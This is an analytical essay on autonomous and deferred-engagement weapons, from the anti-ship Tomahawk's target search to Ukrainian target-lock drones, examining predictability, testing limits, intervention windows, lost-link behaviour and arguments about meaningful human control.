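The Harpoon did not need a long search because its flight was too short for the target to get very far. Holland explains in *Outlaw Shark* that the missile had a range of about 60 miles and flew to the target's reported position before switching on its seeker. At about 480 knots, near the top of the Tomahawk's speed range, a missile covers 60 nautical miles in seven and a half minutes. A 20-knot ship moves 2.5 nautical miles in that time, so it could be anywhere within an area of about 20 square nautical miles. For a target 250 nautical miles away, roughly four times as far, the flight takes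 about 31 minutes and the area grows to about 340 square nautical miles, 17 times as large.

The Navy originally planned a range of 140 miles for the anti-ship Tomahawk. Walter Locke, who ran the programme, extended the range because Soviet missiles could reach 250 miles, and a new engine eventually increased it to more than 300 nautical miles. According to Holland, the longer flight required a search at the end, which Locke modelled on the scout bombers at the Battle of Midway in 1942. In a test in December 1976, the missile flew 175 nautical miles towards its target and then searched for another 173 before finding it, all without a link to a controller.

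At the Tomahawk's cruising speed, that search would have taken 20 to 32 minutes. A 20-knot ship could have moved another 7 to 11 nautical miles in that time.

The missile was a clear case of deferred engagement, and the crew could not correct or recall it after launch. Work says the search pattern was meant to cover the distance the target could have travelled at maximum speed since launch. The age of the original sighting added to that distance.

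The Navy tried to keep sightings up to date. In an experiment called OUTLAW SHARK, a computer in Naples condensed intelligence about ships and relayed it to a submarine, sometimes within six minutes of detection. The operational system was slower in everyday use, but Naval Gazing's *Tomahawk Part 2* (2020), a blog post on naval history, says its delay between sensor and shooter was usually less than an hour, down from several hours in the early 1970s. Many sensors did not report continuously, so between reports the system assumed that each ship had kept its estimated course and speed.

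The search also used fuel. Naval Gazing gives the missile an effective range of about 250 nautical miles, although it could fly about 450. Planners tried to reduce the risk of hitting the wrong ship by choosing a route on which the missile was likely to detect the target and unlikely to detect merchant ships. The missile also searched for radar signals typical of the target.

These precautions were not enough to make the outcome predictable. Naval Gazing describes a 1980s simulation in which the Navy's side fired 139 missiles. Seventeen hit the intended target, 53 hit other enemy ships, eight hit neutral ships and the other 61 hit none of these. The Navy had wanted 90% to hit the intended target, but only 12% did.

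The blog takes most of its details about targeting from a book by the naval analyst Norman Friedman and does not describe the traffic in the simulation, so the figures can't be generalised to other seas. They do show how much the error rate depends on the commander's aim. Of the 78 hits, 61 were on the wrong ship for a captain who wanted to sink a particular cruiser, but only eight were for a captain who wanted to sink any Soviet warship. Jacques makes the same distinction in his model, where the other enemy vehicles count as lookalikes if a munition has to find one specific target, and as successes if any of them will do.

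The risk to neutral ships also affected who could authorise a launch. The Submarine Review argued that commanders ashore should control the use of the missile instead of the submarine's captain, because an attack on a possibly misidentified target 200 miles away could have political consequences. Commanders ashore would have had more information at launch but no more ability than the captain to change the missile's course afterwards.

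### Why the Navy gave it up

The anti-ship Tomahawk entered service on surface ships in 1982 and on submarines in 1983. The Navy withdrew it in 1994, according to the Seaforces Online web page *RGM-109 Tomahawk UGM TLAM*. Work says nobody ever used it in combat.

Accounts differ on why the Navy gave up the missile. The U.S. Naval Institute calls it "relatively short-lived" and blames targeting, because the fleet could not at the time identify ships several hundred miles away and a fast ship could move a long way while the missile was in the air. Naval Gazing emphasises the end of the Cold War, after which the Navy quickly discarded the missile and converted its stock for land attack. Neither account quotes an official decision.

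Rivalry within the Navy may also have contributed to the withdrawal. Engel, in *The Politics of Naval Innovation*, reports that admirals from the aircraft carrier community opposed the missile's adoption in the 1970s because it threatened the role of carrier-based aircraft, but that doesn't explain why it was withdrawn some 20 years later.

The Navy knew from the start that the anti-ship Tomahawk might hit the wrong ship and kept it for more than a decade anyway, so the evidence doesn't support the simple explanation that it dropped the missile because of this risk. Around 1991, however, the Soviet fleet largely ceased to be a threat, and the land-attack Tomahawk became famous in the Gulf War. The land-attack version also avoided much of the targeting problem, because a headquarters or a power station does not move during the flight.

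The two explanations are compatible, and the encounter model suggests how they might fit together. While many Soviet warships were at sea, a missile that missed its intended target had a fair chance of finding another warship. Once most of those were gone, merchant ships would have made up a much larger share of what it met, as construction vehicles did on the tank road. If nine-tenths of the enemy ships were removed from the 1980s simulation and hits on them fell in proportion, neutral ships would account for about half of the remaining hits. This is a rough calculation, and there is no evidence that the Navy reasoned this way.

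### Fresher information or a wider search

Operators can replace a stale estimate during the flight. The Soviet Navy did this during the Cold War, using aircraft to find targets and send updates to missiles after launch. American submarine doctrine emphasised stealth and ruled out this kind of coordination.

The US Navy later adopted a similar approach. C4ISRNET's *Networking enables Tomahawk to hit moving target* (2015) describes a test in which a destroyer fired a newer Tomahawk on a pre-planned route. A surveillance aircraft sent a moving ship's position to a control centre, which passed it to the missile in flight, and the missile hit the ship. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, reported that the Navy planned to start developing a new anti-ship version in 2017. Naval Gazing's *Tomahawk Part 4* says that this version adds a seeker to the existing data link.

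If the missile receives its last update on the target's position three minutes before arriving, a 20-knot ship can have moved only one nautical mile since then, and the area it could be in shrinks from 314 square nautical miles to about three. But this requires a working link and something that can still detect the target.

Another approach is to let the missiles search more widely. CIMSEC (2024) argues that groups of missiles could share information and sweep the area around a warship's last known position, letting fleets fire on less information and at a faster pace. This is a good way to find the target, because a fleet that waits for a perfect position may never fire, and a wide search on an empty ocean endangers few other ships.

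Searching a larger area makes identification harder in busy waters. If the missiles search four times the area in equally dense traffic, they meet about four times as many neutral ships. To keep the expected number of mistaken attacks the same, they would have to be only a quarter as likely to mistake any one of those ships for the target.

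## Predictability of the system itself

The calculations for the tank road assumed that the weapon works as designed and that the commander knows its error rates. Both assumptions are doubtful if the weapon's software learned to recognise targets from examples. Engineers can't test such software on every scene it might encounter, and it may fail in a scene that looks ordinary to a person.

### A landmine that always works

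Reliability is how often a system works without failure. Predictability is how well a person can foresee what the system will do in given circumstances. Understandability is how well a person can grasp why it does what it does.

A weapon that is reliable and easy to understand is often predictable too, but not always. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) gives the example of an anti-personnel landmine. The mine may be highly reliable, detonating every time something above a certain weight presses on it, and its mechanism is simple enough for anyone to understand. But the soldier who lays it doesn't know who or what will step on it, or when, so the consequences of laying it are highly unpredictable.

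Suppose engineers build an anti-tank mine with a camera and a neural network, a program that has learned from thousands of labelled pictures to tell tanks from other vehicles. This mine may be more predictable than one with a pressure plate, because it lets most lorries pass. It is harder to understand, because the engineers can't point to a rule that explains why it let one lorry pass and blew up another. If damp gets into the cameras and one mine in five never goes off, the mines are also less reliable, but a commander who knows about the damp can still predict roughly how a field of them will perform.

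Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, writes that AI should ideally do what people expect, for reasons they can understand. Armed forces have a motive to accept AI that behaves as expected even if they can't understand why. Kwik and Van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, describe strong military incentives to adopt advanced AI, including opaque models that give up transparency for performance.

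Scholars disagree about how much this loss matters. The philosopher Wood warns against overvaluing explainable AI in military use. An explanation can help engineers find a fault before the weapon enters service. It is less useful to a commander whose drone is already out of contact, because any explanation of a strike would arrive after the strike.

### The same input never comes twice

A weapon can be predictable in two senses. Technical predictability here means that the same input produces the same output. Operational predictability means that people can foresee what the system will do in a real setting, with traffic, weather and enemies. The ICRC similarly distinguishes between knowing how a weapon works and knowing the outcome of using it.

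A Harpy passes the technical test if it attacks every time it detects the right type of radar signal and never otherwise, even though its crew can't say which radar it will strike. Most neural networks also pass if their settings stay fixed, because they normally give the same answer when fed the identical image twice. But a camera on a moving drone almost never records the identical image twice. The light, the angle and the dust on the lens change, and a difference that a person would hardly notice is sometimes enough to change the answer. Technical predictability in this strict sense is easy to achieve but is of little use to a commander.

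The ICRC reported in 2019 that existing autonomous weapons generally used simple, rule-based software, and that people mostly used them in places like the open sea or around military bases and switched on the autonomous modes for limited periods. The weapons' good record is partly due to the places where people used them. The ICRC stresses that predictability depends on the environment as well as the design, so a system that behaves predictably in one environment may stop doing so when the environment changes.

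### Unfamiliar scenes and deliberate deception

A network's error rate in testing applies to scenes like those in the test. If most of the training pictures of tanks show muddy fields and most of the pictures of lorries show paved roads, the network may have learned partly to recognise mud. It could perform very well on similar pictures but mistake a lorry on a muddy farm track for a tank. A person would not make that mistake, and the ICRC says that image-recognition systems make mistakes a human never would, because they do not understand meaning or context.

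A commander also can't count on the software to signal that a scene is unfamiliar. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), writing mainly for military readers without a technical background, warn of AI that behaves confidently even when it is wrong. A rule to hold fire when confidence is low won't help if the software classifies a milk lorry as a target with high confidence.

A longer active period makes this problem worse. A commander who activates a weapon at noon for half an hour can compare the light, weather and traffic with the test conditions. If the weapon stays active until the next morning, it will encounter dusk, headlights and perhaps fog. The extra hours matter less where conditions change little, such as in deep water.

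Enemies can also create unfamiliar scenes on purpose, using old techniques such as decoys and camouflage. The ICRC lists machine learning's vulnerability to trickery among the factors that worsen its core problems. A plywood tank that draws a missile is mainly a military nuisance, but deception endangers civilians when it draws fire onto something civilian. It also endangers them when enemy soldiers disguise their vehicles as civilian ones, because the attacker may respond by loosening the target profile.

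A long delay before the strike also gives the enemy more time to deceive the weapon. A missile that arrives within minutes can encounter only the decoys already in place, but if a weapon stays overhead for hours, the enemy may notice it, watch what it ignores and adapt. A trick that works against one drone will probably work against every drone with the same software.

### Machines that react to each other

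Several systems can behave unpredictably together even if each one follows its rules. In an example with invented numbers, two drones share what they detect. Drone A initially treats an object as equally likely to be a tank or a bulldozer. A blurry image favours the tank by four to one, so A's software puts the chance of a tank at 80%. A sends this result to drone B, which has no view of the object, and B sends the same assessment back.

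If A's software counts the message from B as a second, independent sighting, it multiplies the odds by four again, to 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%. Another exchange of the same kind raises the odds to 64 to 1, or 98%, even though neither drone has recorded a new image and the object may still be a bulldozer.

Engineers can prevent this error by recording the source of every report. They have much less influence over how their weapon interacts with an enemy's. Two opposing systems might each treat the other's defensive move as an attack, and neither side can test that encounter in advance because it doesn't have the other's software.

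Interactions between machines can cause more surprises the longer the machines operate. Drones that exchange messages for six hours have more time to build up an error than drones that do so for six minutes, and opposing systems have more opportunities to meet. This source of surprise hardly grows with time for a single weapon that has no contact with other machines.

### Software that changes, or fails to

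Some AI systems keep learning after deployment. HS Today's *‘Critical Oversight, Resources, and Provisions’ Needed for DoD Acquisitions* quotes an earlier report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The report says that military AI should improve as it encounters more data, but that someone has to monitor it continuously in case the new data makes it worse.

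A weapon that learned while active would be hard to predict, because its behavior could gradually change from what the engineers tested. The longer it was active, the more it could change without a new test. A simple remedy is to freeze the software before activation.

Even if a weapon's software stays the same, the conditions it was built for can change. In a review of AI purchases across the US government, GAO lists the concern that a model's performance may degrade over time and lead to unreliable outputs. An army may repaint its vehicles or fit them with new cages against drones, and a network trained on last year's pictures will then be out of date. This is a minor worry over a two-hour flight, but it could be a serious one for a weapon that lies in wait for months.

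Engineers may discover a fault in a weapon after it has been activated. If they can't reach the weapon to update its software, the fault remains. Installing a new version is usually better, but the commander decided to activate the weapon based on how the old version behaved, so somebody then has to decide again whether it should stay active.

### What a clean test record establishes

Suppose a weapon goes through 300 trials, each with a civilian vehicle, and never mistakes one for a target. Its true error rate is probably low, but it may not be zero. If the rate were 1%, the chance of 300 trials in a row without an error would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. Any higher rate would make that result even less likely. The trials therefore support the claim that the rate is below 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

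After n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. If the failure rate is p, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to exp(−np) for small p. Since exp(−3) is about 0.05, this chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, so p is about 3/n. For 300 trials, the bound is about 1% with no failures and about 1.6% with one.

A failure rate below 1% per encounter can still add up to a serious risk, because a weapon that stays active for a long time can have many encounters. The table applies the highest failure rate consistent with each record to 100 independent encounters with civilian vehicles.

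| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of at least one mistake in 100 encounters at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | Almost certain |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

The last column shows the worst case that the evidence can't rule out, and the true rate may be far below the bound. In steady traffic, a commander who wants to keep a weapon active for twice as long needs about twice as many clean trials to have the same assurance that it will make no mistake in that time.

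The rule also requires the trials to be independent. Suppose the testers ran the 300 trials by repeating ten scenes 30 times each, and the result depends almost entirely on the scene. They then have ten independent results, and the upper bound is about 26%.

Even 300 independent trials only support a claim about conditions like those in the test. Suppose all of them took place in daylight, and the weapon's error rate is 1% by day but 20% at night. More daylight trials would not reveal the night rate, however many were run. The commander can rely on the 1% figure during an afternoon, but over a full day in which half the encounters come after dark, the average error rate is 10.5%.

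Deception is even harder to test for. The 3/n rule applies to cases that resemble a random draw, but an enemy looks for cases in which the weapon fails. If the weapon fails in one scene in 10,000, random testing will probably miss it, but an enemy who finds that scene can recreate it every day. It is worth having a team try to fool the weapon, but the result depends on how inventive the team is and can't be converted into a failure rate.

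Simulation makes it practical to run 30,000 trials, but the trials cover a condition such as fog only if the developers thought to include it. Geopolitical Hub's *Black Box paradox* describes AI systems that behave predictably in simulated operations but produce unexpected results in the field because of unanticipated inputs, deception and changing conditions.

Testing is therefore most useful when it also establishes the conditions in which the weapon stops working. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that human judgment over a military AI system requires a robust understanding of its operating boundaries, which comes from development, rigorous testing and training (*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, 2026). A result such as "below 1% in daylight on dry roads, untested at night"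 is more useful to a commander than a single average because it gives a reason to switch the weapon off at dusk.

### Ten projects at the Pentagon

In October 2026, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* examined how the Department of Defense applies its guidance on responsible AI. GAO looked at selected uses from the 378 that the department had reported by February 2026, including automatic target recognition.

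The main results come from a survey of ten officials about ten projects, not all of them weapons. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story, six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, which the Pentagon's guidelines encourage. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the guidelines.

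Testing is meant partly to find risks, so the six projects where officials reported them are not necessarily the worrying ones. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that the other four officials said their offices had identified no risks. Their projects may be harmless or at an early stage, or their teams may not have looked hard enough.

It is more concerning that three officials didn't know about monitoring, because a model that was accurate on delivery can become less accurate without anyone changing it. Monitoring here means checking the quality of a system's outputs over its service life. It is different from supervising a weapon during an attack, and a weapon could have either without the other.

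GAO conducted the survey from June to August 2025, when some projects were in early stages. It cautions that ten cases can't show how common these problems are across the department. GAO asked about safeguards but did not measure accuracy, so the survey can't show how often the target-recognition software would misidentify a vehicle at night or in snow.

Answers may come slowly, judging by the staffing. By February 2026 the division in charge of responsible AI had filled three of its ten positions, according to Military Times, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's implementation plan were still incomplete in April. The department agreed with GAO's recommendations to address the staffing and to charter its working council on responsible AI.

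Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued in January that moving too slowly on military AI is a greater risk to national security than imperfect alignment. That argument could justify fielding a system with a known weakness, particularly against an enemy who already has a similar system. But it is a poor reason not to measure the weakness, because commanders then could not know how much risk they were accepting. GAO also notes that the department created its responsible AI programme partly to speed up adoption by giving people reason to trust the systems.

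### Soldiers are unpredictable too

Defenders of autonomous weapons can answer much of this criticism well by pointing out that soldiers are unpredictable too. Soldiers get tired, frightened and angry, and they misidentify vehicles. Armies don't run 300 controlled trials on a soldier before posting him to a checkpoint. Heller argues that critics tend to compare autonomous weapons with an idealised person who sees accurately and reasons calmly.

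On this view, a known error rate is enough. If a weapon wrongly attacks one civilian vehicle in 1,000, and soldiers in the same position wrongly attack one in 100, insisting on soldiers leads to more civilian deaths. The commander doesn't need to understand the software, just as a doctor can prescribe an effective drug without knowing exactly how it works.

One reply is that copies of the same software make the same mistakes. Suppose 100 soldiers each judge one vehicle a day, with a 1% chance of error. If their errors are independent, they will make one mistake a day on average, and the chance of five or more on a given day is about 0.3%. Now suppose 100 copies of one program do the same task, and all of them fail in a particular kind of fog that occurs on one day in 100. The average is still one mistake a day, but all 100 copies fail on the same day and none fail on the other 99.

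Correlation also weakens cross-checks. If two soldiers must agree before anyone fires, and each is wrong once in 100 cases, independently of the other, both will be wrong once in 10,000 cases. Two copies of a program with the same error rate that receive the same image will both be wrong once in 100 cases, so the second copy does not reduce the error rate.

This reply is sound, though the example exaggerates the contrast. Copies on different roads receive different inputs and won't all fail at once. Soldiers' errors are correlated too, because soldiers share training, orders and rumours, and a unit that has just lost a comrade may become more dangerous as a whole. Shared software even has an advantage, because engineers who find a fault can correct it in every copy, whereas nobody can correct tiredness in every soldier. But this advantage depends on someone noticing the first mistake and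 being able to reach the other weapons. A correction would come too late for 100 drones that are out of contact for the next six hours.

Another reply is that an error rate can't be used to predict which case will go wrong. That alone doesn't make a weapon unusable, since artillery crews don't know exactly where each shell will land either. But they do know that their shells will fall around the aim point, so they can check that area for civilians beforehand. A recognition error depends on resemblance to a target rather than distance from an aim point, so it can occur wherever the wrong vehicle happens to be in the search area. The commander can't know that location in advance and so can't check it.

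The case for relying on an error rate is therefore strongest when conditions closely match the test and will stay that way, as when a ship's gun defends against missiles on an empty sea. A weapon with a better record than a human crew is probably the safer choice there, and requiring someone to understand every step of its software would add little. The case is much weaker for a drone that searches inhabited areas for hours, because the rate was measured elsewhere and the commander has less and less reason to think it still applies as conditions change.

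Soldiers' error rates also change with the scene, and often nobody has measured them. But a soldier who sees something strange can hold fire and radio to ask what it is, though many don't, especially under fire. A weapon without a communications link can't ask anyone, and it can hold fire only if its software detects that something is strange.

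## Control after activation

When the software detects nothing unusual, a supervisor can still stop a weapon from firing, but only if they see the problem and get a command to the weapon in time. "Situational control" here means the ability to change or stop a weapon's behaviour in response to the current situation rather than the one at activation.

The ICRC says a supervisor needs situational awareness (understanding what is happening, what it means and what will happen next), enough time to intervene, and a means of intervening, such as a communication link or a physical switch. All three are necessary. An operator with clear video but a broken transmitter cannot intervene, while one with a working transmitter but no video can stop the weapon but has no basis for deciding when to do so. The ICRC considers supervision and the ability to deactivate a weapon minimum requirements, but does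 not think they guarantee control.

Supervision also depends partly on prediction. The ICRC points out that to judge when to step in, a supervisor must know what the system will do next, which is easier in a predictable environment. If five vehicles are on the screen and the operator can't tell which one the drone will attack, they have to either call off every attack near a civilian vehicle or risk letting the drone hit one.

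### The intervention window

The intervention window is the time between the first sign that an engagement is coming and the last moment at which someone can stop it. Within that time the operator has to notice the sign and decide what to do, and the command has to reach the weapon and take effect. A veto works only if:

time to notice + time to decide + time to transmit + time to take effect < intervention window

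Suppose a drone over the tank road alerts its operator 20 seconds before the last moment at which it can break off an attack. The operator takes 10 seconds to notice the alert and 15 to study the picture and decide. The command then takes 2 seconds to reach the drone, which needs 3 more to turn away. The total is 30 seconds, so the command takes effect 10 seconds too late. The operator cannot stop this attack, even if the stop button works perfectly and the manual gives the operator a veto over every attack.

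A faster link would save at most 2 seconds. The 5-second pause that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed would widen the window to 25 seconds, which is still too short. An alert 15 seconds earlier would be enough. The ICRC suggests designing weapons so that the operator always gets an alert and enough time to intervene before an attack begins. This is feasible for a drone that can circle once more before attacking, but the crew of a ship's gun can't have 30 seconds to intervene if an incoming missile will arrive in 10.

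An average response time can hide failures. If half of all interventions take 15 seconds and the other half take 45, the average of 30 seconds fits within a 40-second window, even though half the interventions come too late.

The reason to stop an attack may also appear after the alert. With a 60-second window and a 30-second response, the operator can act on anything that becomes visible in the first 30 seconds. If a bus comes into view after that, it is too late to stop the attack. At 50 km/h, the bus can travel more than 400 metres in the remaining half-minute. Every supervised attack ends with a period, equal to the operator's response time, when the weapon is no more controllable than a fire-and-forget missile.

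A long wait before an attack does not give the operator more time to veto it. A drone that has circled for six hours may still give only 20 seconds' notice. But during those six hours, the commander can withdraw the weapon before any target appears, for example after hearing that refugees are heading for the road. The ICRC similarly distinguishes between intervening in a specific function and intervening in the system's broader goals. Even when the veto over individual attacks is useless, people can still have some control over the mission, as long as the communications link works and somebody is following events.

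Stopping a system can be more dangerous than letting it continue for a while. The ICRC gives the example of an aircraft, which can't stop in mid-air and whose pilot may cause a disaster by taking over from the autopilot without knowing the current situation. A drone that breaks off its attack still carries its warhead and has to go somewhere. The operator therefore needs a safe alternative as well as a stop button.

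### When the link fails

A remote supervisor cannot intervene when the link fails, whether because of jamming, terrain or a broken antenna. People have to choose before launch what the weapon will do if this happens, which is called its lost-link behaviour. They have four basic options, whose drawbacks depend on the weapon and the place.

| Behaviour | Cost to the force | Risk to civilians |
|---|---|---|
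| Abort (disarm, crash or self-destruct) | Loses the drone and the attack | Debris or an unexploded warhead where the drone comes down |
| Return | Loses the attack, and may reveal the launch site | Low if the drone can find its way, but it carries a warhead over whatever lies on the route |
| Hold and wait for the link | Uses fuel and exposes the drone to enemy fire | Low while it waits, but it needs another rule for when the fuel runs low |
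| Continue | Keeps the attack, but nobody can redirect it | Nobody can call off the attack if civilians appear |

Suppose 100 drones are each approaching a target that an operator has chosen, and 40 of them lose their links. Operators with working links call off one attack in 20, usually because they have seen a civilian. If the 40 drones abort, the force loses 38 attacks that the operators would have allowed and avoids two that they would have stopped. If the drones continue, the force carries out all 40, including those two. A commander facing heavy jamming has a strong incentive to let the drones continue, and the incentive grows as jamming gets worse.

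This estimate applies only to targets that people have already chosen. If the drones were still searching when they lost their links, the operators' record of calling off attacks on chosen targets would be little help in predicting what the software would select by itself.

Jamming can also endanger the people it is meant to protect. If a drone will continue its attack even when jammed, jamming it may not stop the attack but may cut off the only person who could have noticed a school beside the target.

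*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) describes the 2012 version of the American directive on autonomous weapons. Under this version, a weapon that can't complete an engagement consistently with its operator's intentions should either seek further input or terminate the engagement. A drone without a link can't seek input, so it would have to terminate. But if the operator had already chosen the target, continuing might still be consistent with the operator's intentions, and the rule would then allow it.

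### Drones that finish the flight alone

In Ukraine, jamming has made it common to let drones continue an attack after they lose their signal. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research organisation, reports that since at least mid-2023 both Russia and Ukraine have focused increasingly on machine vision, software that lets a drone store the image of a target and follow it even if it moves. Ukraine wanted to solve the problem of drones losing their signal before reaching the target.

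The practice seems to have spread quickly. Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* cites the institute's finding that neither side was yet using AI drones at scale. By December 2025, Ukrainian pilots increasingly relied on such systems, according to TechCentral.ie's *Ukrainian drone pilots use AI to bypass Russian signal jamming* (2025).

Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst with Ukraine's 413th Unmanned Systems Regiment, said many Ukrainian drones have a function called "target lock". According to HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, a Spanish summary of his interview with Business Insider, the operator identifies and marks a target on the screen, and the software then tracks it. If the link fails during the final approach, the drone continues to the marked target.

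An attack manoeuvre can break the operator's link to the weapon, even without jamming. The Hornet, a Ukrainian strike drone with this function, communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal and can lose its connection in a steep dive.

Target lock removes less control than one might expect from the word "autonomous". Mother Jones reported that software takes over for the last 500 metres on many drones, and a drone flying at 100 km/h covers that distance in 18 seconds. If the link is lost at the start of that stretch and the pilot would have needed about 2 seconds to react and turn away, the pilot loses about 16 seconds in which they could have aborted the strike. A civilian could walk into the area in that time, but the pilot saw the target and its surroundings less than half a minute before the strike.

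It is less clear who chooses the targets on longer flights. Zhluktenko says that people keep a significant role in all the systems now in use, especially in choosing the target. But Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, relays a different account of the same Hornet drone from Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence intelligence company Janes. He told the BBC that Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornets towards a rough target area more than 100 miles away and use AI to direct them onto Russian military targets as the drones find them.

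Both accounts could be true. The software might find a vehicle and show it to an operator, who marks it over the satellite link, or the drone might have different modes for different missions. The Hornet is a remotely controlled weapon with a brief unsupervised final phase if an operator marks every target, but it is in the same category as the Harpy if its software selects targets after launch. The public evidence does not show whether an operator marks every target, or whether that changes when the link fails.

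Other reports are similarly ambiguous. In *Without GPS and constant communication*, published by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, an expert says an operator can guide a drone to the target area, where it searches for and identifies the target by itself, even without contact with the operator. He also warns that an error on a 200-kilometre flight could endanger civilians or friendly forces. He is describing a possible use of drones, and it isn't clear how often Ukrainian units use them this way.

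Reports of Russian autonomy often concern navigation. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) describes long-range drones that compare the ground below with stored pictures, which makes them less dependent on satellite signals. A drone can navigate this way to coordinates that a person chose. *Very difficult to defeat* (Moroziuk, 2026) reports that Russia has also fitted long-range drones with cameras and mesh networks, in which drones relay signals for one another. Such a network could preserve human control by keeping an operator in contact with a drone over Kyiv. The V2U, which reportedly selects targets without an operator, would be a more serious case.

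Claims about an enemy's drones need particular caution. According to Litnarovych, in *Russia Claims Ukraine Is Using AI Drones That Lock Onto Faces*, Russian military sources say that Ukrainian drones guide themselves towards people by recognising faces and body heat, but nobody has independently verified this.

None of these accounts includes figures for how often drones attack after losing contact, how often they hit something other than the chosen target, or what they do when they lose sight of that target. Without such figures, nobody outside the armed forces can calculate how much harm civilians suffer in this war when drones continue an attack after losing contact.

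Armed forces can also respond to jamming by protecting the link. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that Ukraine's National Guard has increased the share of its drones that trail a fibre-optic cable from about a fifth to 70%. A cable gives the enemy no radio signal to jam, so the pilot can keep control until impact. But a drone can fly only as far as its cable, so this solution does not work for a strike 100 miles away.

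### The argument that deferral removes control

Critics of autonomous weapons have a more general objection to long delays, which doesn't depend on jamming or slow operators. It can be set out as an argument with three premises:

1. To control an attack, people must be able to respond to the facts as they are when the attack happens.
2. After activation, only the machine responds to those facts.
3. The machine's responses cover only what people foresaw.

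People therefore do not control how the attack responds to anything they did not foresee, and they are likely to foresee less when the delay between activation and attack is longer.

The claim that only the machine responds is true of a Harpy and, in practice, of the drone with the 20-second window. It is false of a weapon whose supervisor has a working veto, so the argument applies only to delay without effective supervision.

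Software that has learned from examples will respond in some way to scenes its engineers never imagined. The response may be right, but nobody decided beforehand that the weapon should respond that way. If the weapon spares an unfamiliar ambulance because the paint confuses its software, the commander did not control that result, even though it is good.

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, use a similar argument against a Dutch government proposal that commanders can exercise enough control when they plan an attack. They accept that this may work for a known military objective whose location was mapped in advance, but argue that it works badly for a weapon that searches for targets, because the conditions that justified activation can change quickly. Their example is the Harpy NG, a later version of the Harpy that can search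 for up to nine hours, during which the enemy could move a radar from an uninhabited area to a site beside a school or hospital.

### Shells can't be recalled either

Artillery is a problem for this argument. Once a crew has fired a shell, nobody can recall it or respond to new facts, such as a family walking into the target area. Yet few people would say that gunners, or archers before them, had no control over their fire. This suggests that control does not always require the ability to respond to the facts at the moment of impact.

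The ICRC distinguishes weapons such as artillery from autonomous weapons by what the user chooses at launch. An artillery crew chooses the specific target, time and place, even though the shell takes time to arrive. This distinction deals well with the choice of target, but not with the risk to bystanders.

The artillery example shows that the first premise is too strict. People can control an attack by responding to the facts at the time of the strike, or by having good reason at launch to expect that the relevant facts will stay as they are. Gunners usually have such a reason, because the shell's flight is short and they know which area to check. A crew that fires a cruise missile at a bunker two hours away has good reason to expect that the bunker will still be there, but weaker reason to expect that the same people will be around it.

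The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, whom Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss, makes this idea more precise. On his account, a commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if it would not occur in those situations without the order. An order to fire on a crossroads meets both conditions for the outcome "a shell lands near the crossroads". An order to activate a Harpy may meet them for "the drone attacks a radar of this type, if one is operating in the area". It doesn't meet them for "the drone attacks a radar that isn't next to a hospital", because that depends on where the enemy puts its radars. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that commanders must also be confident that the real battlefield resembles the one they have in mind. That confidence is hard to justify in a chaotic battle or a long search.

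The British experience with the Brimstone missile suggests that armed forces take the distinction seriously. In one mode, the missile finds its own target inside a "kill box" that an operator has designated. It can't loiter, so the operator needs to believe that a valid target is already there. An early version that worked only in this mode was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and the Royal Air Force had the missile modified to let a person select the target with a laser. The lack of recall was probably not the main concern, because British forces could fire other weapons there that nobody could recall.

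The corrected argument supports the narrower conclusion that deferral removes control over a fact if nobody had good reason at activation to predict it and nobody can respond to it when it matters.

### Directives written in advance

If the machine can respond only to situations people foresaw, a commander could try to plan for more of them. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes that commanders write an "advance control directive" before deploying an autonomous system that will be out of contact. She adapts the idea from the advance care directive in medicine, in which people state which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide.

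A control directive would describe the system and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it may operate in, and the missions it is authorised to perform. It would also record the commander's goals and attitude to risk, the relevant law, safety procedures, and who is responsible for what. Commanders would prepare it with lawyers, engineers and experts in simulation. During the mission, the system would compare what its sensors detect with the scenarios in the directive, carry out the response authorised for the matching scenario, and keep a record to send to the commander when contact returns.

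Devitt wants commanders to rehearse at a speed that suits people. A simulation can slow down a fast system so commanders can examine each decision, or compress weeks of an underwater vehicle's patrol into events that hold their attention. They can then make the difficult choices calmly, instead of in the few seconds before a strike.

For the tank road, the directive might require the drone to attack only tanks in a column of three or more, to hold if it detects people on foot within 200 metres, and to return if it loses contact. When people appear on the road and the drone holds, it is carrying out a decision the commander made hours earlier. This is a real form of control, and it answers the argument about deferral in every situation that the directive covers and the sensors can recognise.

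The medical analogy also shows the proposal's weakness. Devitt acknowledges a large body of evidence that care directives have failed to improve important outcomes. Decisions near the end of life change quickly with the patient's condition, and the possibilities are hard to discuss in enough depth beforehand. She replies that autonomous systems, unlike people, can be restricted to a few functions and won't change their minds about the agreement. She doesn't claim that a directive makes any particular weapon acceptable. Her less controversial examples include robots that search for trapped miners and torpedoes that disable a ship.

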